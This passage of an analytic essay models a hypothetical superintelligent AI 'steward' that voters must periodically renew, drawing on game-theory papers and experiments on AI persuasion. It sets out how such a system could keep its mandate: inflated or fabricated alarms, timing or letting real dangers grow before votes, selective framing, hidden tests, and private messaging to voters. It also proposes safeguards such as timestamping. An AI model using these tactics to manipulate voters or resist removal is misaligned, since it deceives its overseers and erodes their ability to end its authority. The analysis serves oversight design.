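For a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. The steward gives the same report for everything above 0.3, and voters respond as if the severity were 0.65. The virus that would kill 30,000 people might be at 0.35 on this scale, and the one that would kill 300 million might be at 0.95. Voters would hear the same alarm for both, so they would overreact to the smaller danger and underreact to the larger one. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the boundary reaches zero, and the steward can't convey anything.

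A smaller bias allows more ranges, but they are uneven. Wolitzky shows that in this case each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. A steward with a bias of only 0.02 can use at most five ranges, with boundaries at 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. It can therefore describe minor dangers quite precisely, but its top range covers more than a third of the scale, so voters get the least detail about the dangers that matter most. Voters believe the steward when it says that a danger is small, because it has no reason to understate one.

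Voters allow for the exaggeration, so they don't overestimate dangers on average, and the steward doesn't gain from it. In this version of the model, both the voters and the steward prefer more informative reports, so the steward would be better off if it could stop itself from exaggerating.

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that, for almost every level of bias, communication can improve if a few messages are randomly scrambled on the way to the receiver. Voters who received a report of a small danger would know that it might be a scrambled report of a large one, so they would respond a bit more strongly. This would make the steward more willing to admit that a danger was small. But someone other than the steward would have to run the scrambler, and a society that had kept control of such a channel might have better uses for it.

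In the simplest renewal vote, voters decide only whether to renew the steward's authority, not how much to grant. Suppose they want to renew when the expected severity is at least 0.6, while the steward sincerely thinks renewal is right above 0.4. The steward raises the alarm whenever severity exceeds 0.4, and because the average severity in those cases is 0.7, voters renew. The steward's threshold therefore replaces theirs, and they would have refused a third of these renewals if they had known the severity. If the disagreement were larger, and the steward thought renewal was right above 0.1, the average severity behind an alarm would be only 0.55. Voters would then ignore every alarm, leaving everyone unprotected even in the worst emergencies.

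### Partial trust and the honest steward

Real institutions are often between a binding commitment and cheap talk. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models an institution that announces how it will report. It follows the announced method with some probability, called its credibility. Otherwise, its superior secretly learns the truth and picks the message. The receiver can't tell whether the message came from the announced method or from the superior.

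In their example, a country's leader wants a firm to make a large investment and asks the central bank for a report on the economy. The firm initially thinks good and bad economies are equally likely. It will invest 2 units if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, nothing if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is bad, and 1 unit in between. With a fully credible bank, the leader chooses a vague report and gets an average investment of 1.5. If the bank's credibility is only two-thirds, a vague report no longer convinces the firm to invest 2 units. The leader has to order a fully revealing report so that good news is still convincing despite the risk of interference. Average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's average profit rises from 0.25 to 0.33, so the firm benefits from trusting the bank less. Just below two-thirds, no report can convince the firm to invest 2 units,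 and average investment drops to 1, the same as with no information.

For the steward's vote, the corresponding credibility cutoff is 4/7, or about 57%. A steward that escapes its announced policy will always raise the alarm, so even if that policy allows no false alarms, the steward will raise them in a share of quiet periods equal to 1 minus its credibility. As before, voters will tolerate false alarms in at most 3/7 of quiet periods, so credibility has to be at least 4/7. Above that level, the steward can still win the full 60% of votes by announcing fewer false alarms to make up for the cheating. At 80% credibility, for example, it would announce false alarms in 2/7 of quiet periods, and cheating would bring the total to 3/7. Below 4/7, the most it can win drops straight from 60% of votes to zero.

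Unlike the firm, voters don't benefit from mild distrust. They are equally badly off at every credibility level above the cutoff, because an alarm always leaves them at exactly 50%. The firm benefited because it had a middle option and a leader who had been using vague reports to exploit it. If voters also had a middle option, such as a six-month extension covering only laboratories, a little distrust might force the steward to tell them more.

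The same arithmetic applies to an honest steward when people aren't sure that it is honest. Suppose it raises the alarm only in real crises, but voters think there is a 50% chance that it is the kind that raises one before every vote. They then consider an alarm only twice as likely in a crisis as in a quiet period, so they again put the chance of a real crisis at about 46% and let the mandate lapse. Up to 300 million people die from a real virus because a dishonest steward could have copied any warning the honest one could give. Voters would have believed every alarm if they had been 58% sure of the steward's honesty, but none if they had been 56% sure.

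Ballyk describes a milder version of this problem among human advisers. Financial advisers and doctors may know that they want what their clients want, but clients are often unsure of this and frequently reject the advice, especially when they don't fully trust the adviser. Unlike the voters, though, these clients can get a second opinion.

Doubt about the steward's aims weakens its alarms more than its reassurances. Blume and colleagues review a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the receiver doesn't know how biased the sender is. An unbiased sender can reveal the exact severity when it is low enough, but not when it is high, because biased senders also report high severities. So people can take an honest steward's word that this year's flu is mild, but not its word that a virus was engineered.

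The monopoly causes this problem even if the steward never abuses it. A society might spend decades building an honest steward and still let its mandate lapse in the one crisis the steward was built for, because no one but the builders could see that they had succeeded. Making the steward more honest wouldn't help unless voters could see the improvement.

### Voters who misjudge the steward

In the models so far, voters are rational: they understand the steward's incentives and draw the correct conclusion from every report. On average, such voters can't end up worse off by listening to the steward than by ignoring it, but real voters can. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, it may be because they aren't fully rational.

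If voters take every alarm at face value, the steward can win every vote by raising an alarm beforehand. Over 100 votes, this leads to 70 needless renewals, while voters who never listened to the steward would make only 30 mistakes. This can happen even if voters are not completely gullible. If they believe that the steward raises false alarms in 20% of quiet periods, like the flood watchman, an alarm raises their estimate of the chance of a real crisis to 68%. They will then renew every time, even though the steward actually raises an alarm in every quiet period. An alarm wins the vote as long as voters believe the false-alarm rate is no more than 3/7, whatever the true rate is.

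People allow for an adviser's motives to some extent. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, decision makers partly discounted recommendations from biased experts, and most subjects showed some reluctance to lie. They conclude that disclosing an expert's incentives can improve communication but doesn't necessarily lead to unbiased advice. The human reluctance to lie makes some trust in human advisers reasonable, but nobody can assume that an AI steward shares it.

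A few naive voters may not do much harm. Blume and colleagues describe Chen's version of Sobel and Crawford's model, which adds small proportions of honest senders and naive receivers. As both proportions shrink toward zero, the outcome approaches the most informative one in the original model. In a renewal vote, naive voters would matter mainly if there were enough of them to decide a close result.

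Voters can also make the subtler mistake of forgetting where their prior came from. After 20 years of an epistemic monopoly, their sense of how dangerous the world is will have come largely from the steward's routine bulletins. Suppose they would have put the chance of a crisis at 10% without the bulletins, and the bulletins raised this to 30% whatever the facts were. Voters who treat the 30% as their own independent judgment are counting the steward's word twice. With a threshold of 50%, this mistake raises the steward's maximum renewal rate from 20% to 60%.

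Treating the electorate as a single reasoner also hides a way around the ceiling. Kamenica and Gentzkow's results extend to many listeners if everyone hears the same public report. Extending them is much harder if the sender can contact each person privately and the listeners care about each other's actions, as voters do. A superintelligent steward could presumably talk privately with every voter on Earth.

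Under majority rule, the steward could win about 90% of votes by sending different messages to different voters. It would alarm every voter in the 30 crises and, in 60 of the 70 quiet periods, a new random group of just over half of them. Each voter would then hear about 30 genuine alarms and about 30 false ones, so a voter who hears an alarm would still see a roughly 50% chance that the crisis is real, and the steward would win all 90 votes. This works only if voters consider their own message in isolation. In a false alarm, nearly half the population would have heard nothing, so neighbors who compared messages would soon notice. Requiring every report to go to everyone would bring the maximum back down to 60%.

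## Timing a real danger to coincide with the vote

A steward that never lies can still mislead voters by choosing when to report a danger. Suppose it detects an average of six real dangers a year, at random times. If it reports each one immediately, there is about a 39% chance that at least one report will fall in the month of the vote. If it can delay each report by up to three months, it can also use dangers detected in the previous three months, and the chance that it will have one to report in the month of the vote rises to about 86%.

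These figures come from the usual formula for independent random events, in which the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−expected number). Six dangers a year means 0.5 in an average month and 2 in an average four months:

immediate reporting: 1 − e^(−0.5) = 39%

reports held for up to three months: 1 − e^(−2) = 86%

Every report is accurate, but voters also learn from how many reports they hear. Suppose that dangers arrive at this rate in quiet periods and four times as fast in a grave crisis, and that voters judge by the reports they hear in the month of the vote. If the steward reports promptly, voters will hear two or more reports in 59% of crises but only 9% of quiet periods. Hearing that many would raise their estimate of the chance of a crisis from 30% to 74%, above their renewal threshold of 50%. If the steward saves its reports for the month of the vote, voters will hear two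 or more in 59% of quiet periods as well. Voters who knew this would raise their estimate only to 42% and let the mandate lapse, but those who assumed the reports were prompt would renew it.

A steward that saves up its reports leaves three silent months before the vote. But in a quiet period, a steward that reports promptly would also have three silent months about 22% of the time, so one gap is weak evidence. The chance that a prompt steward would have the same gap before four votes in a row is about 1 in 400, but four votes take many years. A steward that saves up reports could also avoid the gap by reporting a few minor dangers on time.

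### Why false claims tend to come late

People have some reason to distrust a revelation just before an election. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models a sender who learns privately, at a random moment, that it has a claim to release. The sender knows whether the claim is good, meaning that investigation would tend to support it, or bad, meaning that investigation would tend to undermine it. It can release the claim at once, wait, or say nothing. Release exposes the claim to *scrutiny*, which is public testing by methods the sender doesn't control. Scrutiny continues until a deadline, such as an election, when the sender wants the public to believe the claim as strongly as possible. For a steward, a genuine emergency would be a good claim, and an exaggerated or fabricated one a bad claim.

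In equilibrium, bad claims come out later than good ones on average, and some never come out. If good and bad claims came out on the same dates, voters would learn nothing from the date, so a sender with a bad claim would do better to hold it until after the deadline and avoid scrutiny. If only good claims came out on some early date, voters would fully believe anything released that day, so senders with bad claims would want to release them then too. Voters therefore believe an early claim more at first, by just enough to offset the greater risk of exposure.

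Gratton and his coauthors also work out a version in which investigators can disprove a false claim but can never prove a true one. Over the range of dates when bad claims come out, voters' belief at the moment of release is:

belief on release = s ÷ (1 − s × (e^(λt) − 1))

Here s is what voters believe on the day of the vote if they have heard nothing, t is the time left, and λ is the rate at which scrutiny exposes false claims. Suppose the prior is 30%, there are four months until the vote, the steward finds something to report at an average rate of once every two months, and outsiders have a 29% chance of exposing a false claim in any given month. The formulas then give:

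| Months left at release | Belief on release | Chance of exposing a false claim before the vote | Belief at the vote if nobody exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 75% | 84% |
| 3 | 34% | 65% | 60% |
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 42% |
| 1 | 23% | 29% | 30% |
| 0 | 21% | 0% | 21% |

A steward with a false claim does equally well in every row. If it releases the claim four months early, it has a 25% chance of ending at 84% and otherwise ends at zero, which averages 21%, the same as saying nothing. A genuine claim can't be disproved, so a steward with one gets the full figure in the last column and prefers to release it immediately. Among claims released before the vote, 27% of the genuine ones and 41% of the false ones come out in the last two months.

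This version assumes that each extra percentage point of belief is worth the same to the sender, which might be true if the sender didn't know the voters' threshold. If the sender does know it, the result is weaker. Under certain conditions, bad claims still come out no earlier than good ones, but both may come out immediately.

Gratton and colleagues tested the prediction on scandals about US presidents. They used a dataset by Nyhan that records when the *Washington Post* first mentioned each scandal, and kept the 15 scandals from the first terms of the five presidents between 1977 and 2008 who ran for reelection. Using later newspapers, court decisions and books, they classified a scandal as real if conclusive evidence of misconduct emerged, and as fake if a libel case succeeded or everyone involved was cleared. Most of the fake scandals appeared in the three months before the election,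 while the real ones were spread across the term.

Fifteen cases is a very small sample. Over the full term, the difference in timing is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.114). Over the last 60 weeks it is highly significant (p = 0.003), but this result rests on only ten scandals. The researchers also classified the scandals themselves. One, over loans to Iraq, didn't fit their procedure, so they counted it as real and found that counting it as fake made no important difference.

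Their larger test covered companies that first sold shares to the public in the United States between 1983 and 2016. A company that leaves more time between announcing the sale and the first day of trading gives investors longer to examine it. Companies whose shares later beat the market tended to leave more time, both among the 529 companies measured after three years and among the 403 measured after five. Only the five-year data fit the exact pattern the model predicts. The test also can't show that weak companies hurried to avoid scrutiny, because they may have just needed money sooner.

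### Timing without scrutiny

If nobody can scrutinize the steward, the public can't use the date of an alarm to judge whether the steward is honest. This is an inference from the model, since Gratton and his coauthors always assume some scrutiny. Early release is risky for a dishonest sender only because investigators have more time to expose the lie. If the exposure rate in the formula is zero, the belief on release is the same on every date, which in the example is the prior of 30%. A steward could announce a fabricated virus two years before the vote as safely as the night before.

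Voters who had learned from human politics to trust early claims might then be easier to fool. In UNSW's *Vital Signs*, Holden, one of the economists behind the model, applied it to the *New York Times*' report on Donald Trump's taxes. The report appeared about five weeks before the 2020 election, and Holden took that lead time as a reason for confidence. This makes sense for a claim that other people could quickly prove or disprove. But early timing is informative because the claim might be disproved before the vote, and a steward could make a claim just as early without that risk if nobody else could check it.

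A real danger that the steward has held back raises a different problem, because scrutiny would confirm the danger. In the model, a sender with a true claim wants as much scrutiny as possible and speaks immediately. But the model doesn't include the possibility that people might deal with the danger before the vote or stop being frightened of it. A steward that expects either has a reason to wait. An outside laboratory couldn't detect the delay from a sample of the virus, so someone would have to find out when the steward first knew of the danger.

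Even with human officials, it is hard to establish whether they timed an announcement to coincide with a vote. Eleven days before the 2016 US presidential election, FBI director James Comey announced that the bureau was reopening its investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. Gratton and his coauthors recount that Comey wrote that he had learned of the new material only the day before, while his critics said the FBI had had it for weeks.

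*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) explains why such uncertainty makes delay possible. In its model, company managers can stay silent but can't lie. If investors know that a manager has news, they take silence to mean that the news is terrible. Managers whose news is merely poor therefore speak up, which makes the remaining silence look worse, until everyone discloses. But if investors don't know whether the manager has learned anything, a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

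Suppose a company is worth between $0 and $100 million, with every value equally likely, and investors think there is a 50% chance that the manager knows the value. A manager who knows the value will stay silent if it is below about $41 million. If investors are 90% sure that the manager knows, the cutoff falls to about $24 million.

In the same way, voters can't distinguish a steward that is withholding news of a danger from one that has found nothing. Investors grow more suspicious of the manager's silence over time, because he is more and more likely to have learned something by now, but voters have no similar reason to grow suspicious of the steward, because new dangers keep arriving at random times.

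### A warning before a surveillance vote

On Wednesday, February 14, 2024, Representative Mike Turner, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, publicly called on President Biden to declassify everything about an unspecified "serious national security threat." The House was about to vote on changes to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant and also picks up messages from Americans. According to Common Dreams' *Critics Question Timing of Russian Space Nuke Warnings*, House leaders abruptly canceled the vote that Wednesday, a day before it was due. Unnamed officials had just told reporters that Russia was making progress on a nuclear weapon in space that could attack satellites.

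Critics accused Turner of using the threat to block limits on surveillance. The American Prospect (2024) called the warning a stunt to influence the vote and noted that much of the information was already public. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, accused House Republicans of creating a "fake national security" distraction just as lawmakers were ready to ban warrantless searches of Americans' communications.

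Turner replied on NBC that Sunday that the surveillance law was important, but "this is about Russia and the administration taking action" (The Hill, *Turner says he was 'concerned' that White House was 'sleepwalking'*). He said he had been worried that the White House was sleepwalking into an international crisis.

The threat was real but not immediate. The day after Turner's warning, White House spokesman John Kirby confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite capability, but said Russia had not deployed it and nobody's safety was immediately at risk. Jim Himes, the committee's top Democrat, had seen the same intelligence and called the threat serious but "medium-to-long term," according to The Week's *Russian nuclear 'satellite killer' report roils Congress*. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin later testified that a nuclear device in space would have devastating consequences for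 many countries' satellites, Dayton Daily News reported.

Why the warning came that week is less clear. Kirby told reporters that the government had known of the Russian work for many months, if not years, but had become more confident about it only in recent weeks, according to CBS News. He also said officials were already working to declassify parts of the intelligence when Turner spoke, Fortune (2024) reported. National security adviser Jake Sullivan said he was surprised, because he was due to brief Turner the next day. Turner said his committee had notified Congress in consultation with the administration, according to The Daily Wire's *House Intel Chair Defends Statement Warning Of ‘Destabilizing Foreign Military Capability’*. He may have been trying to influence the surveillance vote, to push a slow administration into acting, or both.

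The Kremlin's spokesman suspected a different vote, calling the American claims a ruse to make Congress approve aid for Ukraine. When several important votes are pending, almost any warning will come just before one of them, so the timing is only weak evidence of intent. Congress renewed Section 702 later in 2024 with minor reforms, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), but nobody can say whether the warning made a difference.

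Turner also had much less control than a steward would have. The intelligence wasn't his, and within a day a political opponent and the White House had told the public there was no need to panic. The public learned from them how urgent the threat was, but not why Turner had spoken when he did.

### Letting a danger grow

A steward can also choose when to act on a real danger. Suppose it notices three people buying equipment to make a virus. It could have the police stop them that week, and few voters would hear about it. Or it could watch them for six months until they have a working virus, then raise the alarm just before the vote. The emergency would be real by then, and any laboratory that tested a sample would confirm it.

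In the earlier example, 30 of 100 votes took place during a grave crisis and 21 during a minor danger that the steward could overstate. If the steward instead let all 21 minor dangers grow into grave crises, it could report only the truth and still win 51 renewals instead of 30. Voters who knew how often crises were under way, but not why, would start with a 51% prior probability of a crisis, so they would renew even without an alarm. They would be right to do so by their own standard, which is only whether the crisis is real, but they would also be rewarding the steward for failing to prevent it.

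Proving that a steward had timed a real danger to coincide with the vote would be very difficult. Human investigators often watch suspects for months to gather evidence or find accomplices, and a steward could give the same explanation for waiting. It might also sincerely believe that a few months of extra risk were worth another five years in office. Outsiders would need to know what the steward knew and what it could have done earlier, and they would probably have to rely on its own forecast to judge the second.

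### Remedies aimed at timing

The most direct remedy is to require the steward to report every danger when it detects it, with a timestamp that nobody can alter unnoticed. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, makes such a timestamp possible. The hash changes completely if anyone changes the file, and it doesn't reveal the file's contents. The steward would send the hash of each new record to archives it doesn't control. When it later released the record, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the record had existed, unchanged, on the date the archives received the hash. The steward could timestamp a dangerous genome this way without publishing it.

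A timestamp proves that a record is at least as old as its stated date, but it doesn't rule out that the steward knew of the danger earlier. A steward could leave a detection out of the log until shortly before the vote and then stamp it with that day's date. To prevent this, the sensors would have to stamp their own readings and send copies elsewhere before the steward could intervene, so people would need to control some of the hardware.

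Someone must also define what counts as a detection. Kirby described both years of awareness of the Russian weapon and a few weeks of greater confidence, so an official could honestly date its discovery to either. A steward might log thousands of faint suspicions so that it always had an old one to turn into an alarm. A better rule would require the steward to report any danger above a low probability, and would open every record to outsiders after a fixed period, even if the suspicion came to nothing. Outsiders could then see how long similar suspicions usually took to become alarms, and whether they took less time just before votes. This would catch only delays, not fabrications, because the record of a fabricated virus can be correctly timestamped.

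Another option is to draw the date of the vote at random. Work by Acharya and colleagues gives this some support. In their model, managers who know the date of outside news that will affect their share price go quiet just before it, because good news might lift the price above what their own disclosure would achieve. If the date is random, this silence disappears. Gratton and colleagues, however, find that a random deadline doesn't change their results, so bad claims still come out later than good ones.

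A worldwide vote also needs some notice. Suppose officials choose the month at random and announce it just as the month begins. A steward could prepare by always holding back every report of a danger for three months, so that it had some in reserve. It would still have an 86% chance of having at least one danger to report. But it would have to delay reporting all 30 of the dangers that arrive in an average five-year term, compared with about 1.5 if it knew the date. Delaying 20 times as many reports would give doctors, police and suspicious engineers far more chances to notice. It would also expose people to more dangers while the steward waited, which an honest but overconfident steward might not accept.

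More than a third of the world's countries ban campaigning for a day or more before an election, according to Gratton and his coauthors. A similar ban on alarms would stop last-minute manipulation, but it would also silence a genuine warning when people might have only days to act. Instead, an alarm in the last few months before a vote could automatically extend the steward's authority for, say, another four months, after which people would vote again. At the exposure rate in the earlier table, outsiders would have a 75% chance of exposing a false alarm in that time. Without the extension, they would have no chance of exposing one raised on the day of the vote before people voted. If the danger were real, four months might be enough for health agencies to test a vaccine and show whether they still need the steward.

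A steward that saves up real dangers could prepare for both votes. It would have a danger to report in both voting months about 75% of the time, down from 86% for a single vote, so the extension does little unless people use the time to investigate, which requires evidence that doesn't come from the steward. The rules would also have to prevent a new alarm from triggering another extension, or the steward could keep extending its term by four months.

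Section 702 shows how easily this can happen. In March 2026, with the law due to expire on April 20, President Trump urged Congress to extend it for 18 months and cited military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026). Attempts to pass five-year and 18-month renewals failed, so Congress extended the program to April 30, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. On April 30 it extended the program again, to June 12. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* called such extensions a regular ritual. Congress chose each of these extensions, and an automatic one would be even easier to repeat. The date of the last permitted vote should be fixed in advance, whatever majority a longer extension requires.

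Voters would also be under less pressure if the mandate's lapse didn't stop all work immediately. The Brennan Center, which wants Section 702 reformed, argues that surveillance could continue until March 2027 even if the law expired, because a court had already approved it for a year. A mandate could likewise let work on one named danger continue under human direction for a few months after the steward's general authority ended. If the steward announced a virus the night before the vote, voters could let the mandate lapse without abandoning the search for it.

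## Framing a real danger: selection, comparison and omission

A steward that reports every danger on time can still mislead people with an accurate description. In a hypothetical example, a dangerous virus has a 0.1% chance of escaping from a laboratory each year. To estimate the death toll, the steward simulates 1,000 outbreaks. Half of them kill fewer than 50,000 people, the average toll is 2 million, and the worst outbreak kills 300 million. Suppose that nobody could produce better estimates and that the steward never misstates them.

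The steward can tell voters that the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000 a year, which sounds remote. It can also tell them that the chance is about 5% over 50 years:

1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9%

If the yearly risk was once 0.02%, the steward can say that it has risen fivefold. Or it can say that an escape could kill 300 million people. Someone who hears only the first description might vote differently from someone who hears only the second, though both are true.

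### The choices behind a true warning

| What the steward tells voters | What it chose | What voters need to redo the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | A horizon of one year | A calculator |
| About 5% over 50 years | A horizon of 50 years | A calculator, plus forecasts for later years if the risk will change |
| Five times as high as it was | A baseline year with a risk of 0.02% | The estimates for every other year |
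| Up to 300 million deaths | The worst of 1,000 simulations | The results of all 1,000 |
| As high as 0.3% a year | The most alarming of three models | All three models and their data |
| The most dangerous virus in any laboratory | A comparison with other laboratory viruses | Estimates for other kinds of danger |

The chance of an escape during the five-year mandate is about 0.5%. The 50-year figure covers ten terms, although people will vote again after one. It would be fairer if letting the mandate lapse meant giving up the steward's protection permanently.

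The choice of baseline can even reverse the apparent trend. If the yearly risk was 0.02% twenty years ago, 0.12% at the last vote and is 0.10% now, it has risen fivefold in twenty years but fallen by a sixth since the vote. Calling the rise fivefold also obscures how small it is, at 8 extra chances in 10,000 each year.

The worst case depends partly on how many simulations the steward runs. With 100,000 instead of 1,000, it would probably find an outbreak worse than the one that killed 300 million. The median would mislead voters in the other direction, by understating the danger. Half the simulated outbreaks kill fewer than 50,000 people, but a few kill so many that the average is 40 times higher.

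Suppose three models fit past accidents equally well but put the yearly risk at 0.03%, 0.1% and 0.3%. The steward can truthfully say that estimates run as high as 0.3% without telling voters that an equally good estimate is a tenth of that. It has just as much freedom in choosing comparisons. A 0.1% chance of an average of 2 million deaths works out at 2,000 deaths a year, or a yearly risk of 1 in 4 million for each of the world's 8 billion people. The steward could compare that with risks people accept every day, or it could compare the 300 million deaths with the worst wars in history.

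The choice of time horizon is the least worrying because voters can convert a 50-year risk to a yearly one themselves. They need old estimates, unpublished simulations or rejected models to undo the other choices, and these are all in the steward's archive.

### What suspicious voters can force into the open

Voters could respond by assuming the worst about anything the steward leaves out. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that buyers can force a salesman to reveal everything about his product by assuming that any information he withholds is unfavorable.

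The same could happen to a steward that announced only the worst death toll. Voters know that any set of simulations has a median, so they would infer from the steward's silence that the median was tiny. A steward with a larger median would publish it to avoid that impression, just as company managers disclose poor results when investors know the managers have results.

Managers can stay silent if the audience doesn't know whether they have anything to disclose, an exception that goes back to *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985).

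It can matter a great deal whether outsiders know how much a steward has found out. Suppose a steward tests whether a virus spreads under 20 different conditions. A grave virus would spread in 80% of them and a mild one in 30%. This virus is mild and spreads in six, and the steward publishes only those six results. Outsiders can verify any result it publishes, but they can't find out how many tests it ran. Voters initially put the chance that the virus is grave at 30% and renew if their estimate reaches 50%, the same figures as before.

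- Voters who believe that the steward ran only six tests will put the chance above 99%.
- Voters who learn about all 20 tests will put it close to zero.
- Voters who think it equally likely that the steward ran six tests or 20, and who know that it hides failures, will put it at about 37%.

The last group is not fooled and lets the mandate lapse. But those voters would also let it lapse if an honest steward had run only six tests and seen a grave virus spread in every one.

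Milgrom's result applies to facts that voters know to ask a steward about, such as the median toll, the five-year risk or the figure at the last vote, because a superintelligent steward can hardly claim that it never worked them out. Dye's applies to facts that voters don't know exist, such as a side experiment or a rejected model. A steward probably has far more of these than any company manager.

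Both results also require that people can verify whatever the steward publishes. Under an epistemic monopoly they can't, so a steward asked for the median could invent one. Even with verification, voters can't always infer from silence that the steward is hiding unfavorable evidence, because an honest steward has good reason to withhold a dangerous genome.

Voters could move more facts into Milgrom's category by requiring the steward to register each test before running it, as medical journals require for clinical trials. Unless outsiders controlled the laboratory, the steward could still test privately first and register only the tests it knew would come out well. Public information might also help. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, find that it can lead company managers to disclose more of their own information.

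### The world without the steward

The claim that gives a steward the most freedom is its causal forecast of what would happen if its mandate lapsed.

Suppose the 0.1% yearly risk of an escape applies while the steward is in office, which gives about 0.5% over the next five-year term. If the steward stopped work and nobody replaced it, the risk over the term would be 2.5%. If national agencies took over under a good handover plan, it would be 0.8%. If another AI did the job equally well, it would stay at 0.5%. If an escape kills 2 million people on average, renewal would save an expected 40,000 lives compared with no replacement, 6,000 compared with the agencies and none compared with the other AI.

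The steward could truthfully announce that the danger would be five times as great if it stopped work and nobody took over. But this comparison hardly matters if agencies are ready to take over. Voters who heard only the steward's figure would overestimate the benefit of renewal by a factor of almost seven.

Anyone who wanted to recalculate the figure would need to know what the steward had prevented. Suppose it says that in its last term it stopped 40 attempts to engineer a virus. Perhaps 39 would have failed anyway because the people involved were incompetent. The steward has the files on all 40, and it alone has worked out what each group would have done next.

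The steward also influences how badly things would go without it. It may have trained the agency staff, written their software and drafted the handover plan. If it did these jobs badly, even through neglect, its gloomy forecast would be accurate, and an auditor who checked only its accuracy would approve the forecast.

An estimate of lives saved from viruses covers only one side of the comparison. It leaves out the harm of keeping a steward that people don't need, including the chance that they will find it harder to remove five years later. To include that harm, the steward would have to forecast its own future misconduct. A steward with good intentions and one that was lying would probably both put the chance of misconduct near zero.

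Voters could at least insist on choosing the alternative themselves, by asking for the risk under a specific handover plan written by the people who would carry it out. They could also rehearse the plan by having agencies run the laboratories in one region for a month without the steward. This would test whether the agencies could do the routine work, but not whether they could stop a rare catastrophe.

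### How well AI already persuades people

Voters might hear the steward's case in conversation, where the steward could answer each person's doubts with another true fact. Current AI systems are good at this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which tens of thousands of British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again.

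Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control group, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Personalizing the argument added less than one point. Some better-known techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

The researchers also used an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. It rated 81% as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, the estimated shift was 15.9 points and almost 30% of the claims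 were inaccurate.

But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that chatbots under pressure to supply more facts run out of accurate ones and start inventing them (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). A steward with access to every sensor reading in the world would have many more accurate facts to use before it ran out.

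*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control conversation, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. Among people who had initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

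Coaching helped the debaters only slightly. They tied with AI only when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The people reading the claims could hardly tell when they were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up.

AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

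### From a chat window to a worldwide vote

None of these experiments involved a decision nearly as serious as renewing a steward's mandate. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation, and most had little reason to care whether they were right. In a real vote, people would have time to argue with friends and listen to opponents. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) also reports contrary research in which AI conversations were no more persuasive than a single basic argument.

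A chatbot can change someone's opinion without changing their vote. Waldron reports that in related experiments on presidential and parliamentary elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland but by less than four in the United States. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* adds that they seldom changed how people planned to vote. Rand says in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* that about one person in 25 in the United States reported a different voting intention, as did about one in 10 in Canada and Poland. Shifts of that size could still decide a close renewal vote.

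The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, mostly about ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Fading would limit a steward that made its case once, years before a vote, but not one that could talk to everybody the week before.

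In other ways the experiments may understate the problem. Participants could later check the claims against news organizations and universities independent of the AI, whereas voters who checked a steward's claims would find the steward's own data. A superintelligent steward would presumably also be more persuasive than the models in these experiments, though nobody knows by how much. There may be a point beyond which better arguments don't persuade people any further.

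### Whether true statements can be dishonest

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of misleading with true statements. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for or against it. When the researchers let GPT-4o lie, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told it to use only accurate arguments, belief still rose by 4.6 points, although more than 90% of the theories were false.

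The instruction therefore helped a great deal, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead, but some of the effect remained. About 6% of the model's claims in favor of the theories were still clearly false, which might explain part of that effect. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because belief also rose by about five points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression, and point out that fact-checkers can't flag accurate claims.

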